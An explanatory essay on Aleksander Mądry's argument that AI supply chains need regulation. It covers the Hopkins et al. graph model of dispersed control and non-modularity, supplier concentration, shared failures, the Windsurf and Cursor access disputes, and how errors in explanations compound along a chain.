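# Aleksander Mądry's argument that AI supply chains need regulation

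## What an AI supply chain is and how Mądry came to argue about it

Most companies that sell an AI product no longer build all of it themselves. They take a model from one supplier, data from another, perhaps a transcription service from a third, and add their own work on top. An AI supply chain is the network of models, datasets and services, together with the organisations providing them, that goes into such a product. (Using AI to run ordinary supply chains, say to schedule deliveries, is a different subject with an unhelpfully similar name.)

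Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), raised the subject of AI supply chains with the US Congress on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A House subcommittee had invited him to a hearing on whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". The last of the four points in his *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) fills about a third of the text. He wrote that companies are deploying AI through layers of suppliers, and that current AI is "not particularly well suited" to this because AI systems affect one another unpredictably when combined. He concluded that policies that overlook the complexity of the chain "seem destined for failure".

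That is a strong conclusion, even though he qualified it with "seem". In March 2023 he had an argument, a worked example and some figures on how fast companies were adopting AI, but no measurements of what happens inside a supply chain.

### The layers behind a hiring tool

For example, a company that wants AI to help it choose whom to hire will probably combine a few models from outside firms rather than write a hiring system from scratch. Those firms may in turn rely on tools from other firms. The chain may begin with a base model, a large general-purpose model on which others build. Mądry's example of a base model was GPT, the model behind ChatGPT.

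His diagram has three levels. The base model is at the top. Beneath it are three specialised models: one summarises text, one turns speech into text and one extracts key facts. At the bottom are products that draw on these layers, including the hiring tool, a podcast app and a personal assistant. The employer who uses the hiring tool is one step further down. An applicant's rejection might therefore rest on a summary of an interview transcript, written by a model that was adapted from GPT by another firm, one the employer may never have heard of.

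"Upstream" means towards the base model and "downstream" means towards the person using the product. In a follow-up blog post that Mądry did not sign, *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) call a résumé summariser "midstream" because it sits between the base model and the hiring tool. They class a component as upstream if people can repurpose it in many different ways. They concede that some things, such as ChatGPT, do not fit neatly into one layer.

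Firms accept so many suppliers mostly because a base model costs so much to build. Mądry cited unofficial estimates that put the cost of developing and running ChatGPT at hundreds of millions of dollars. A model of that kind had hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and its training text was at least 160 times the size of Wikipedia. A company that wants help with hiring cannot pay for that, and neither can the firms that sell it hiring software. But once a base model exists, adapting it takes far less data and computing power. Mądry therefore expected few base models and an "almost Cambrian explosion" of businesses building on them. He counted more than 900 organisations already using OpenAI's models, and noted that in a single week of February 2023, Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap all announced plans to build on OpenAI's systems.

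Competition also encourages firms to rely on AI suppliers. According to Cen and colleagues, a firm can either pay to develop its own AI or build on what upstream suppliers offer. When its rivals build on a supplier's base model, customers come to expect the quality this makes possible, which a model developed in-house will probably not match. Midstream suppliers make it even easier to rely on others' AI, because a firm that buys a ready-made summariser does not have to learn how to get good summaries out of GPT-4.

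*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper in which Mądry and five co-authors formalised the idea, calls the splitting-up of AI development "not inherently harmful". It treats the split as a sign of a healthy, maturing industry, since it cuts costs and lets organisations specialise. In the paper's history, single organisations, often single researchers, at first collected the data, trained the model and tested it themselves. They outsourced data work first. Open collections such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, spared researchers the cost of assembling their own, and services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk sold labelling by outside workers. Training followed, as researchers learned to adapt an existing model to a new task instead of starting again. General-purpose models sped up all of these changes after 2022. The paper's concern is how dividing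 the work affects quality control, liability and regulators' ability to see the whole system.

### The chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues treat a supply chain as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$, which is a set of points (nodes) with arrows (edges) between them. Each node in $V$ is a component, either a model or a dataset. An edge $(v_j, v_i)$ in $E$ runs from $v_j$ to $v_i$ and marks a dependency, meaning that someone uses $v_j$ to produce $v_i$. This makes $v_j$ a parent of $v_i$. An ancestor of $v_i$ is any component from which one can reach $v_i$ by following one or more arrows.

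Their smallest useful example has four components and a structure they consider typical of chains today. In it, a developer wants an app that summarises doctors' appointments.

- $v_0$ is a large general dataset.
- $v_1$ is a base model that its maker trained on $v_0$.
- $v_3$ is a specialised dataset, say of hospital records.
- $v_2$ is the app's model, which the developer produces by fine-tuning $v_1$ on $v_3$, that is, by training the existing model further on new data to suit it to the task.

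The three edges run from $v_0$ to $v_1$, from $v_1$ to $v_2$, and from $v_3$ to $v_2$. The parents of $v_2$ are $v_1$ and $v_3$. Its ancestors are those two plus $v_0$, which the app's developer never handled. The only ancestor of the base model $v_1$ is its parent, $v_0$. The two datasets have no ancestors.

In the paper's notation, the function $h_v$ stands for whatever the developer of component $v$ does to turn its parents into $v$. Here $v_1 = h_{v_1}(v_0)$ and $v_2 = h_{v_2}(v_1, v_3)$. If a different organisation owns each component, the app's developer controls only $h_{v_2}$. It can choose how to fine-tune, but its product also depends on how the base model's maker trained $v_1$ and what went into $v_0$, which it cannot choose.

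Unlike a simple chain, the graph can branch and loop back on itself. For example, a downstream company may use a language model to write articles, and the model's developer may later scrape those articles from the web and train the next version on them. Hopkins and colleagues include only models and datasets in the graph and leave computing power to future work, so a company that rents out the chips on which someone trained $v_1$ has no node.

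### Wider definitions

Other researchers would find that omission strange. In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) define the chain as the logistical processes by which organisations turn raw materials into AI systems, and they follow the hardware from mining to recycling or disposal. Their version has four parts: infrastructure (minerals, chips, software and data centres), preparation, deployment and electronic waste. For ChatGPT, it includes the 259 companies from which the chip designer NVIDIA obtained its tantalum, tin and gold.

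The term had no settled meaning before that either. When Muldoon and colleagues reviewed earlier work, they found one paper using it mainly for software production, another for cloud services and a third, by Muldoon and others, for data annotation. In *Thinking Upstream*, a position paper from the same month as Mądry's testimony, Widder and Wong (2023) wrote about working conditions further up the chain. They compared Nike in the 1990s, which at first disavowed the conditions in its suppliers' factories, with OpenAI in 2023. Critics had objected that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for filtering traumatic content for ChatGPT, and part of OpenAI's answer was that a subcontractor handled their pay and mental health. The graph in the 2025 paper would include the dataset those workers helped to clean as a node, but not the workers themselves.

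Even Mądry's co-authors have used different scopes for "AI supply chain" when writing without him. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) stay close to the narrow version and refer to networks of "outsourced models, data, and tooling". In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk with almost the same title as the joint paper, Cen (2025) includes hardware providers and cloud platforms.

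The narrow scope matters more for Mądry's claim about power than for his technical claim. The technical claim concerns how models and data behave when developers combine them, and where the chips came from is mostly irrelevant to that. But he also told Congress that there would be few base models because they take so much money and computing power to build, and the later graph leaves out the computing power. The base-model developer at the top of Mądry's diagram depends on suppliers too. Muldoon and colleagues point out that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of NVIDIA's best chips, relies on a single Dutch company, ASML, for its most advanced machines.

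### Who wrote what, and when

Mądry signed the testimony alone, but it presented ideas he already shared with a group. He thanked Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and Luis Videgaray for their help, and all three later became his co-authors. *On AI Deployment* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), the first post in their blog series, says the testimony covered "a lot of our thinking". The six co-authors describe themselves as computer scientists plus one economist with a career in public policy. They continued the work because they thought public debate focused on what AI could do and how it might affect society, and paid little attention to who was deploying it and how.

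The dates and bylines below come mainly from the group's blog, Thoughts on AI Policy, and its index page for the *On AI Deployment Series*.

| Date | Text | Is Mądry an author? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Written statement to the House subcommittee | Yes, alone |
| 3 April 2023 | Posts 1 and 2: why deployment matters; what AI supply chains are | Yes |
| 1 May 2023 | Post 3: whether a few firms will supply the base models | Yes |
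| 21 May 2023 | Post 3.5: a dataset on companies that sell AI as a service | Yes |
| 18 June 2023 | Post 4: what upstream suppliers mean for downstream firms | No |
| 7 August 2023 | Post 5: three proposals for regulating AI | No |
| 19 January, 2024 or later | Why supply chains are not value chains | Yes |
| April 2025 (preprint), October 2025 (conference) | The paper with the graph model | Yes, last of six |

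Mądry did not co-write the two pieces marked "No", in which Cen, Aspen Hopkins, Isabella Struckman and Videgaray make the series' regulatory proposals. He did co-write *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023) with Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues. They thought it too early to tell whether a few companies would dominate the market for base models, but could not rule it out.

The blog gives a day and month for the post on value chains, but no year. The post comes after those of September 2023, so it dates from January 2024 at the earliest. Its title states its thesis, that "value chain" and "supply chain" are not interchangeable. In ordinary business usage, a value chain is the series of steps that add value to a product, while a supply chain is the network of suppliers behind it. The group has not applied the distinction strictly since then. The 2025 paper refers to "supply (or value) chains"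 when it describes research on Canadian regulation.

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) published the paper on 15 October 2025, though people sometimes date it to 2023. They are probably confusing it with the second blog post, "AI supply chains (and why they matter)", which has the same six authors and a very similar title. The paper cites that post as a separate work from April 2023. No 2023 version of the paper seems to have circulated, and the current text cites research from 2025, so it cannot be older than that.

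Mądry made his argument to Congress before he joined OpenAI, a major upstream supplier and the maker of the base model in his own example. Later in 2023, he set up the company's Preparedness team to check models for "catastrophic risks" before release, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning and told reporters he would continue to do core safety work. He was then on leave from two posts at MIT, director of its Center for Deployable Machine Learning and a faculty co-lead of its AI Policy Forum, according to NBC Connecticut.

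He resigned from OpenAI in May 2026. On 23 October 2026 the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported that he was going back to OpenAI to work with the scientist Jakub Pachocki (*Prioridad central*, 2026). He was therefore an OpenAI employee when the 2025 paper came out, although Hopkins and colleagues list him under MIT alone. Readers could fairly want to know that, since the paper is about the influence of base-model providers. Its introduction warns that supply chains may concentrate market power in the few companies at the top, so his job doesn't necessarily mean he went easy on OpenAI.

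## How dependence on a few base models concentrates power and spreads failures

Mądry gave Congress two reasons to worry about how few companies can afford to make base models. Those companies would gain power, by which he meant control over "where, when, and how AI is used". And a fault in one of their models could reach people across the whole economy. Either problem can occur without the other. An app suffers from its supplier's faults even if ten other suppliers exist, and a monopolist could charge a ruinous price for a model that works well.

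### Why there might be few suppliers

Training a base model costs the same whether one customer uses it or a million do, so a supplier with many customers has a lower training cost per customer than a small rival. That alone might still leave room for several very rich companies. In their May 2023 blog post, Hopkins, Mądry and colleagues therefore looked for forces that could reduce the number of suppliers further.

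They started with returns to scale. A toy factory gets less out of each extra worker once the floor is crowded, and this normally keeps one company from outgrowing all the others. They wrote that AI had shown no such slowdown, because bigger models trained on more data kept getting better. Nobody knew whether that would last, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A newcomer has to invest a fortune without knowing what the next increase in scale will bring, and the companies already at the frontier are in the best position to take that risk.

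They also considered a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. The loop requires a model to learn from its users and improve fast enough for people to notice. Base models did not seem to meet these conditions in 2023. Developers had begun to collect users' ratings and edits, but they updated their models every few weeks rather than continuously.

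Finally, a base model can become a platform, as the iPhone did for app developers. A company that builds on a model adapts its product to that model's quirks, which makes it harder to switch to a competing model. Products adapted to the same quirks may also work well together, which gives companies another reason to stay with the model.

Hopkins and colleagues concluded only that these effects made concentration "hard to rule out". Two months earlier, Mądry had told Congress that the likely outcome was "only very few companies". Their weaker claim fits the evidence of the time better. According to the post, people were leaving OpenAI and Google to found competitors such as Anthropic, Cohere and Adept, and trade secrets were leaking.

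### What a dominant supplier could do to its customers

In the next post, Cen and colleagues, writing without Mądry, set out what concentration would mean for the companies downstream. A dominant supplier could raise its prices until it had taken most of its customers' profits. It could give some customers better access than others, or watch which products did well and then launch its own versions. Even a well-meaning supplier might change a model without warning or withdraw it, as OpenAI had already done with Codex. With few alternatives on the market, it would be under little pressure to fix problems quickly.

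The case against suppliers entering their customers' markets is less clear-cut than the others, for a reason Cen and colleagues mention in a footnote: two successive monopolies are worse for users than one. Suppose an app priced at $p$ dollars finds $100 - p$ buyers and costs nothing to run. A company that owned both the model and the app would charge users 50 dollars. If one monopolist sells the model and another sells the app, the first charges the second 50 dollars per user, and the second adds its own margin and charges users 75. The footnote's point is that competition among app makers would lower the price, in this case back to 50, but a merger would do the same. A supplier that buys its customer can therefore argue that users will pay less. The merger doesn't help rival app makers who need the same model, and Cen and colleagues advise competition authorities to be "rather skeptical"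 of such purchases. The economists Korinek and Vipra also treat vertical integration, where one company takes over several stages of production, as one of the two main risks to competition in AI. The other is tipping, where a market moves towards domination by a single company.

### How one fault reaches many people

To show how a fault can spread, Mądry gave the example of a base model that is biased against applicants from one high school, perhaps because of an error in data collection. Every hiring tool that used the model would probably inherit the flaw, and graduates of that school would find it harder to get a job anywhere.

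Suppose three employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all the mistakes come from one shared base model, the tools wrongly reject the same people, and the chance is 10%.

Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, the three employers make 300 wrongful rejections whether their tools are independent or share a flaw. Independent tools spread these rejections over 271 people, all but one of whom get past at least one employer, while a shared flaw causes every employer to reject the same 100 people. An auditor who checked a single employer would find a 10% error rate in both cases, and so couldn't tell whether the flaw was shared. Even if only half of each tool's mistakes come from the base model, about 5% of applicants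 are still rejected by every employer, 50 times the figure for independent tools.

The 0.1% figure makes the alternative look better than it is, because human recruiters also share prejudices. It is also unclear how much of a flaw remains after downstream developers adapt the model. One advantage of a shared flaw is that the supplier can fix it for everyone at once, if somebody notices it.

Mądry applied the same reasoning to finance. If many institutions use one language model to analyse their investments, they may all sell the same assets at the same time and drive the price down. He offered this as a possibility and gave no figures. He also asked what would happen to the systems built on a base model if it suddenly went offline. Unlike a hidden bias, an outage is obvious at once, and the damage depends mostly on whether customers have a second supplier ready.

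### Changes that a developer cannot undo

A supplier can also break a customer's product with an update that improves the model for most other customers. If one organisation owned all the components, its teams could fix the problem internally, but when several organisations own them, the downstream developer may have no way to undo the change. Hopkins and colleagues call this situation dispersed control in the 2025 paper.

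They define it on their graph of components. Let $\mathcal{A}_m$ be the ancestors of a component $v$ that are at most $m$ arrows away. For the app that summarises doctors' appointments, $\mathcal{A}_1$ contains the base model and the hospital records, and $\mathcal{A}_2$ adds the data on which the base model's maker trained it. Let $\mathcal{H}_a$ be the range of things that the developer of component $a$ could do to produce it. There is $m$-dispersed control at $v$ if there are choices

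$$\{h'_a \in \mathcal{H}_a\}_{a \in \mathcal{A}_m}$$

for which no new choice of $h'_v$ gives $v$ its original behaviour back. In other words, the suppliers within $m$ steps could do something that the developer of $v$ cannot reverse.

If the maker of the base model retrains it to avoid the subject of drug doses, the app's developer may be able to restore the old behaviour by fine-tuning. If that fails, the app can no longer summarise what the doctor prescribed, and its developer will have to find another base model.

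This definition is easy to meet because one possible irreversible change is enough, however unlikely. A supplier that is free to replace its model with gibberish could cause such a change for almost any customer. The definition therefore identifies which products are exposed, but not how exposed they are. It also keeps the graph fixed, so it leaves out switching suppliers, which Hopkins and colleagues recognise may be the developer's only remedy. How much dispersed control hurts in practice therefore depends on how many good alternatives there are, and so on how concentrated supply is.

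Hopkins and colleagues also worry about a loop in which a developer keeps retraining its model on text that downstream products generated with it. On the graph, this is a cycle from the model $v_0$ to each of the products $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and back, and it may make the text more and more alike. Plenty of material from outside the cycle might dampen the effect. They suggest gauging this with betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a given point in a network lies on the shortest path between two others. Neither of the paper's two case studies tests the idea, so it remains a hypothesis.

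### Two disputes over coding tools

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf, an AI coding tool, had less than five days' notice, although its chief executive said it was ready to pay for everything it used (Blumberg, 2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*). Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was the news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and he also mentioned a shortage of computing power (The Decoder, 2025, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*). OpenAI did not complete the takeover.

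Two of the harms that Cen and colleagues predicted in 2023 are visible here. Competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models on launch day, The American Bazaar reported, while Windsurf did not. Anthropic had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, a few months earlier. Within days, Windsurf found other companies that could run the older Claude models for it, according to the newsletter *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Those companies could not offer Claude 4, the model Windsurf's customers most wanted.

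Cursor had its own dispute a year later, after SpaceX bought it. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* gives the price as $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so a base-model company was buying a product that ran on its competitors' models as well as its own. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide it with future models. OpenAI's stated reasons, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, were that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It acknowledged that the developers who used its models in Cursor would suffer most.

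Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI reversed its decision at the start of December and made a new deal with SpaceX. Even without the deal, Cursor (now called Grok Build) could have fallen back on Grok 4.5, which it had offered since July.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted as they did because they did not want to supply their competitors. Neither dispute involved a monopoly or the sudden outage that Mądry described. The 2023 posts treat competition among suppliers mostly as a solution to dependence. These cases suggest that competition can also cause cut-offs, although it makes them easier to survive.

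### Counting the links

Two disputes can't show how concentrated the whole industry is. The best attempt to measure this is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which Mądry's former co-author led without him. It maps a network of organisations, including chipmakers and investors, rather than models and datasets.

The researchers started with 36 model providers and searched Google for news of their deals and partnerships in every month since November 2022. The searches returned more than 13,000 documents, and the researchers used a language model to extract from them who had supplied, funded or worked with whom. When they checked 50 of these relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status and four had sources they could no longer check. After filtering, the network had 4,520 actors.

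Among established ties between companies, the top 10% of companies hold 80% of the relationship strength, which is the number of ties counted month by month. The study also uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's share, which equals 1 if one company holds everything. The inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI.

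| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 |

The 1,204 companies with ties involving models are about as concentrated as 28 equal ones would be. Competition authorities apply the same concentration index to sales, and under US merger guidelines a market counts as highly concentrated only above 0.18. The numbers are not comparable, because the study counts reported relationships and pools customers with suppliers. Its researchers expect revenue shares to show more concentration.

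The method also favours famous companies. The search started from 36 model providers, so it was bound to find many ties to them, as the researchers acknowledge. And because the study counts a relationship again in each month that a document mentions it, the figures partly measure press coverage. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in all 48 months.

The study's claim that concentration is rising is weaker still. It relies on upward trends in the top 10% share, the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) and 1/HHI, but a rising 1/HHI means less concentration. All three can rise together if the number of large companies and the number of tiny ones both grow. If ten companies have ten ties each, the top 10% is one company with a tenth of the ties, and 1/HHI is 10. If the network grows to twenty such companies and 200 newcomers with one tie each, the top 10% holds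 about half of the ties, yet 1/HHI rises to 73. For someone worried about having too few suppliers to choose from, this is an improvement. Comparing 1/HHI with the growing number of companies, as the researchers recommend for single slices of the network, might save the claim, but the upward trend in 1/HHI alone does not support it.

Their results on chokepoints bear more directly on Mądry's argument. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the network into communities of organisations with many links in common, then counted each organisation's links to members of other communities. Google had 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. For models alone, OpenAI led with 213, followed by Google with 177 and Anthropic with 168. For computing hardware, NVIDIA had 165 and the runner-up, AMD, only 48. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies.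 That may well be true, but a link shows only that two organisations deal with each other, and a customer with links to three model suppliers may be safer than a customer with one. The gap between NVIDIA and AMD is stronger evidence of a chokepoint. Models have several hubs of similar size but hardware has only one, so the tightest chokepoint is in computing power, which Mądry's own graph leaves out.

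Some ties never appear in public documents. In the 2025 talk about the project, Cen said that confidentiality clauses hide many of them.

### Price competition and open-weight models

The market for base models has turned out to be more competitive than Mądry told Congress to expect. The OECD finds that prices have fallen, performance has improved, and the technological lead has changed hands repeatedly. *Contested Ground* (2025), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that the powerful data feedback loops known from search engines and social media "seem to be largely absent" in generative AI. The essay *Up the Stack* describes low switching costs and "relatively interchangeable models", which is hard to reconcile with the platform effects that Hopkins and colleagues thought possible.

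The OECD, however, expects the risks to competition to grow, because a few companies hold the chips, data and skills and are expanding into neighbouring markets. Charles River Associates also finds more concentration further upstream. *Up the Stack* warns that AI developers could move into the products their customers use every day, which are much harder to replace than a model. Anthropic's Claude Code and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor fit that pattern.

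Open-weight models are the best counterargument to the fear that a few suppliers will become all-powerful. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a copy and run it. In their 2023 post, Cen and colleagues mentioned the argument that Google and OpenAI had no technical advantage that would protect them from open competitors, but thought it unclear whether those competitors could keep up once the big developers stopped sharing their models. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* adds that the leading AI companies have a much smaller lead over open-weight models than Google had over Microsoft in search.

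A company with its own copy of a model doesn't have to fear an unannounced update, a withdrawal or a sudden price rise. The supplier therefore loses most of its power over the company, and control is much less dispersed. But the copies still share the same errors. If a hundred hiring tools run on copies of one open-weight model, they can all reject the same applicants, and the model's developer can't correct the copies after finding the flaw.

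## What is lost when AI components are combined

A developer with many suppliers to choose from still has to make their models work together. Mądry told Congress that this is harder with AI than with ordinary software, which works well in many layers. He gave three reasons. Connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves in ways that are hard to predict. Unnoticed overlap in the data behind different components may keep the combined system from performing as expected. And AI systems lack the performance guarantees that reliable validation and auditing would support.

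AI differs from ordinary software in degree. Updates to ordinary software also break other programs, and few companies promise that their code has no faults. But a software package can declare which versions of other packages it needs, and a program called a resolver rejects combinations that don't meet those requirements. If an update causes trouble, the developer can usually go back to the old version. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, find that AI lacks these protections. The behaviour of one component can depend on another in undeclared ways, developers can't return to a combination that used to work, and performance can get worse without warning. For example, after OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, a developer whose product worked best with that model won't be able to go back to it, except perhaps by paying for dedicated capacity.

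### Non-modularity and hidden interactions

Hopkins and colleagues compare modular components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected. AI components are more like the ingredients of a blended soup. After a developer fine-tunes a base model on new data, it is hard to tell what in the result came from the base model and what came from the new data.

Their formal definition of non-modularity uses the functions $h$, which stand for what each developer does to produce a component. A component $v$ with ancestors $a_1, a_2, \dots$ is non-modular if two different sets of choices,

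$$(h_v, h_{a_1}, h_{a_2}, \dots) \neq (h'_v, h'_{a_1}, h'_{a_2}, \dots),$$

lead to the same behaviour in $v$. Suppose an app that summarises doctors' appointments keeps leaving out drug doses. The maker of the base model may have filtered out medical text, or the app's developer may have fine-tuned the model on records that rarely mention doses. If both histories would produce the same app, nobody can find out which one happened by testing the app.

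This definition captures how hard it is to trace a fault, but it leaves out Mądry's original claim that connecting AI systems changes them. It also doesn't separate AI from ordinary software. An ordinary program would count as non-modular too, because a programmer can swap one sorting routine for another without changing the program's results. The practical difference is that a programmer can read the program to see which routine it uses, while a model's parameters are much harder to read.

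Hopkins and colleagues treat the problem with overlapping data as one of hidden interactions. They assume that a developer knows the chain only up to $m$ steps upstream, so any interaction involving components further away is hidden from that developer.

The app's developer might set aside 1,000 hospital records to test the app, without knowing that 300 of them were in the base model's training data. If the app summarises 95% of the familiar records correctly but only 75% of the new ones, it will score 81% on the test. The developer will expect the same accuracy in use but get 75%. The error comes only from using the two datasets together, and each may be good on its own.

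The same example shows why the lack of guarantees matters more in a chain. A supplier's test results may be accurate, yet its customers may learn little from them about the finished product. Neumann and Singh make this argument about safety tests in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens to explanations as suppliers pass them along a chain, and how a supplier's design choices limit its customers. They ran no experiments on hidden overlaps or missing guarantees.

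### How errors in explanations multiply

Experts can't fully explain how a single AI system reaches its conclusions, and Mądry warned that explaining them gets much harder when developers stack systems on top of each other. To study this mathematically, Hopkins and colleagues used a simple kind of explanation called a local linear explanation. The best-known method for producing one, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a straight line to the results. For a hiring tool, this gives a list of weights, such as "one more year of experience raises the score by 0.06".

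For a model $g$ and an input $\mathbf{z}$, the explanation is the matrix of weights $W$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}} \left\| g(\mathbf{z} + \delta\mathbf{u}) - g(\mathbf{z}) - \delta W^{\top}\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random change and $\delta$ sets how large the changes are. (The published formula omits the $\delta$ in front of $W$. Without it, the weights would shrink to zero along with $\delta$.)

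Now suppose that the hiring tool scores applicants from a quality rating produced by another supplier's model, instead of reading their applications directly. The supplier explains that each year of experience adds 3 points to the rating, and the tool's developer finds that each point adds 0.02 to the score. By the chain rule of calculus, the developer can multiply the two and tell the applicant that a year of experience adds 0.06 to the score. This is a supply-chain explanation. Someone with access to the whole chain could get an end-to-end explanation by changing the application and observing the final score.

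LIME only gives estimates, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If both numbers in the example are 10% too high, the result is 3.3 × 0.022, or 0.0726, which is 21% too high.

Theorem 1 in the paper puts a limit on how bad this can get in a chain of $d$ models without branches. Let $e_d$ be the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and $e_1$ the error in the explanation of the final product. Then

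$$e_1 \le C_3^{\,d-1} e_d + C_4 \sum_{t=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,t-1}.$$

In the proof, $C_3$ equals $C_1 + k\sigma^2$, where $C_1$ is an upper bound on the square of how strongly any model responds to its inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimation errors and $k$ is the relevant dimension of the error matrix. $C_4$ equals $C_2 k\sigma^2$, where $C_2$ is an upper bound on the squared size of the explanations that suppliers pass on. Hopkins and colleagues assume that the models are smooth, that LIME's changes are vanishingly small, and that the errors are random, average zero and don't depend on anything upstream. A supplier that slanted its explanations to hide a flaw would break the last assumption.

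For a chain of four models with a starting error of 0.1 and $C_4 = 0.1$, the bound is 8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 1.5 if $C_3 = 2$. If $C_3 = 0.5$, the bound is only about 0.19, and it stays below 0.2 however long the chain gets. So the bound grows exponentially only if $C_3$ is greater than 1.

A small $C_3$ can be misleading because the explanation itself may shrink faster than the error. Suppose each model passes one number to the next, with $C_1 = 0.4$, $C_2 = 1$ and $k\sigma^2 = 0.1$. These values give the same $C_3$ of 0.5 and $C_4$ of 0.1. If the true explanation starts with a squared size of 1 and shrinks as fast as $C_1$ implies, its squared size falls to 0.064 by the final model. The expected squared error falls only from 0.1 to about 0.07. The error is therefore a tenth of the explanation's squared size at the start but larger than it by the end, which makes the explanation nearly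 useless.

Hopkins and colleagues also give an example of a chain that reaches the bound. The example assumes that explanations stay the same size from model to model, which is possible only if $C_1 = 1$. Any estimation error then makes $C_3$ greater than 1, so the exponential growth does occur in at least this case.

### A test on small networks

The theorem covers only unbranched chains, so Hopkins and colleagues ran simulations in which each model could have several suppliers, arranged in a tree. The models were small neural networks trained on synthetic data with 12 features. Networks further upstream were larger, to imitate real chains. In each of 50 trials, the researchers explained 100 inputs both ways and compared the results.

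They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. As the tree got deeper or wider, agreement fell and the typical squared difference between the explanations grew.

They also found that rejected applicants who followed a supply-chain explanation would consistently have to change more to reverse the decision than those who followed an end-to-end explanation. If the boundary between acceptance and rejection is straight, an accurate explanation points along the shortest route across it, so following a less accurate one takes a longer route. A route whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the shortest one is 25% longer, and at 0.5 it is twice as long.

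The simulations probably exaggerate how much a careful supplier would lose. They used 50 or 100 samples for each LIME explanation, while 1,000 is common for language models, and doubling the number of samples roughly halves the variance of the estimates. The end-to-end explanations used as the benchmark were also LIME estimates, so part of the disagreement comes from noise in the benchmark.

A larger difference is that the simulated networks pass numbers to each other, while the language models in today's products usually pass text. Text can't be multiplied, so suppliers would first have to agree on a way to turn it into numbers. Errors probably build up in these products too, but the growth rates from the simulations don't carry over.

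### Asking the whole chain directly

The developer of a hiring tool may not need its suppliers' explanations. LIME only requires sending inputs and reading outputs, so the developer could send altered applications through the entire chain and compute the end-to-end explanation itself.

Hopkins and colleagues respond to this in a footnote. Each explanation would take hundreds or thousands of queries, and suppliers charge per query, so the developer's bill could rise by "multiple orders of magnitude". They assume that developers would avoid this unless they had no choice.

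Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that 50 explanations of GPT-4o's answers, at 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100, or about $2 per explanation. The table below shows what one explanation would cost for an application of 1,500 tokens (pieces of words), again with 1,000 queries. The current prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and, for GPT-6 Luna, its enterprise rate card.

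| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost with 50-token answers | Cost with 1,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | $2.50 / $10 | $4.25 | $13.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.65 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3.50 | $13.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $14.00 | $52.00 |

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for GPT-4o, and it cuts the cost of an explanation from $4.25 to 18 cents. With the strongest model, the cost has gone up. Long answers also add a lot to the cost, because a model that reasons at length before giving a score uses many more output tokens. A chain of three such models would cost about three times as much, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

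Even with cheaper models, an explanation still costs about 1,000 times as much as the decision it explains, which is the ratio Hopkins and colleagues had in mind. But a developer doesn't have to explain every decision in this way. If one applicant in 100 asks for an explanation, the total bill is 11 times as high, which most employers could easily afford with GPT-6 Luna. A podcast app might not be able to afford to explain every recommendation.

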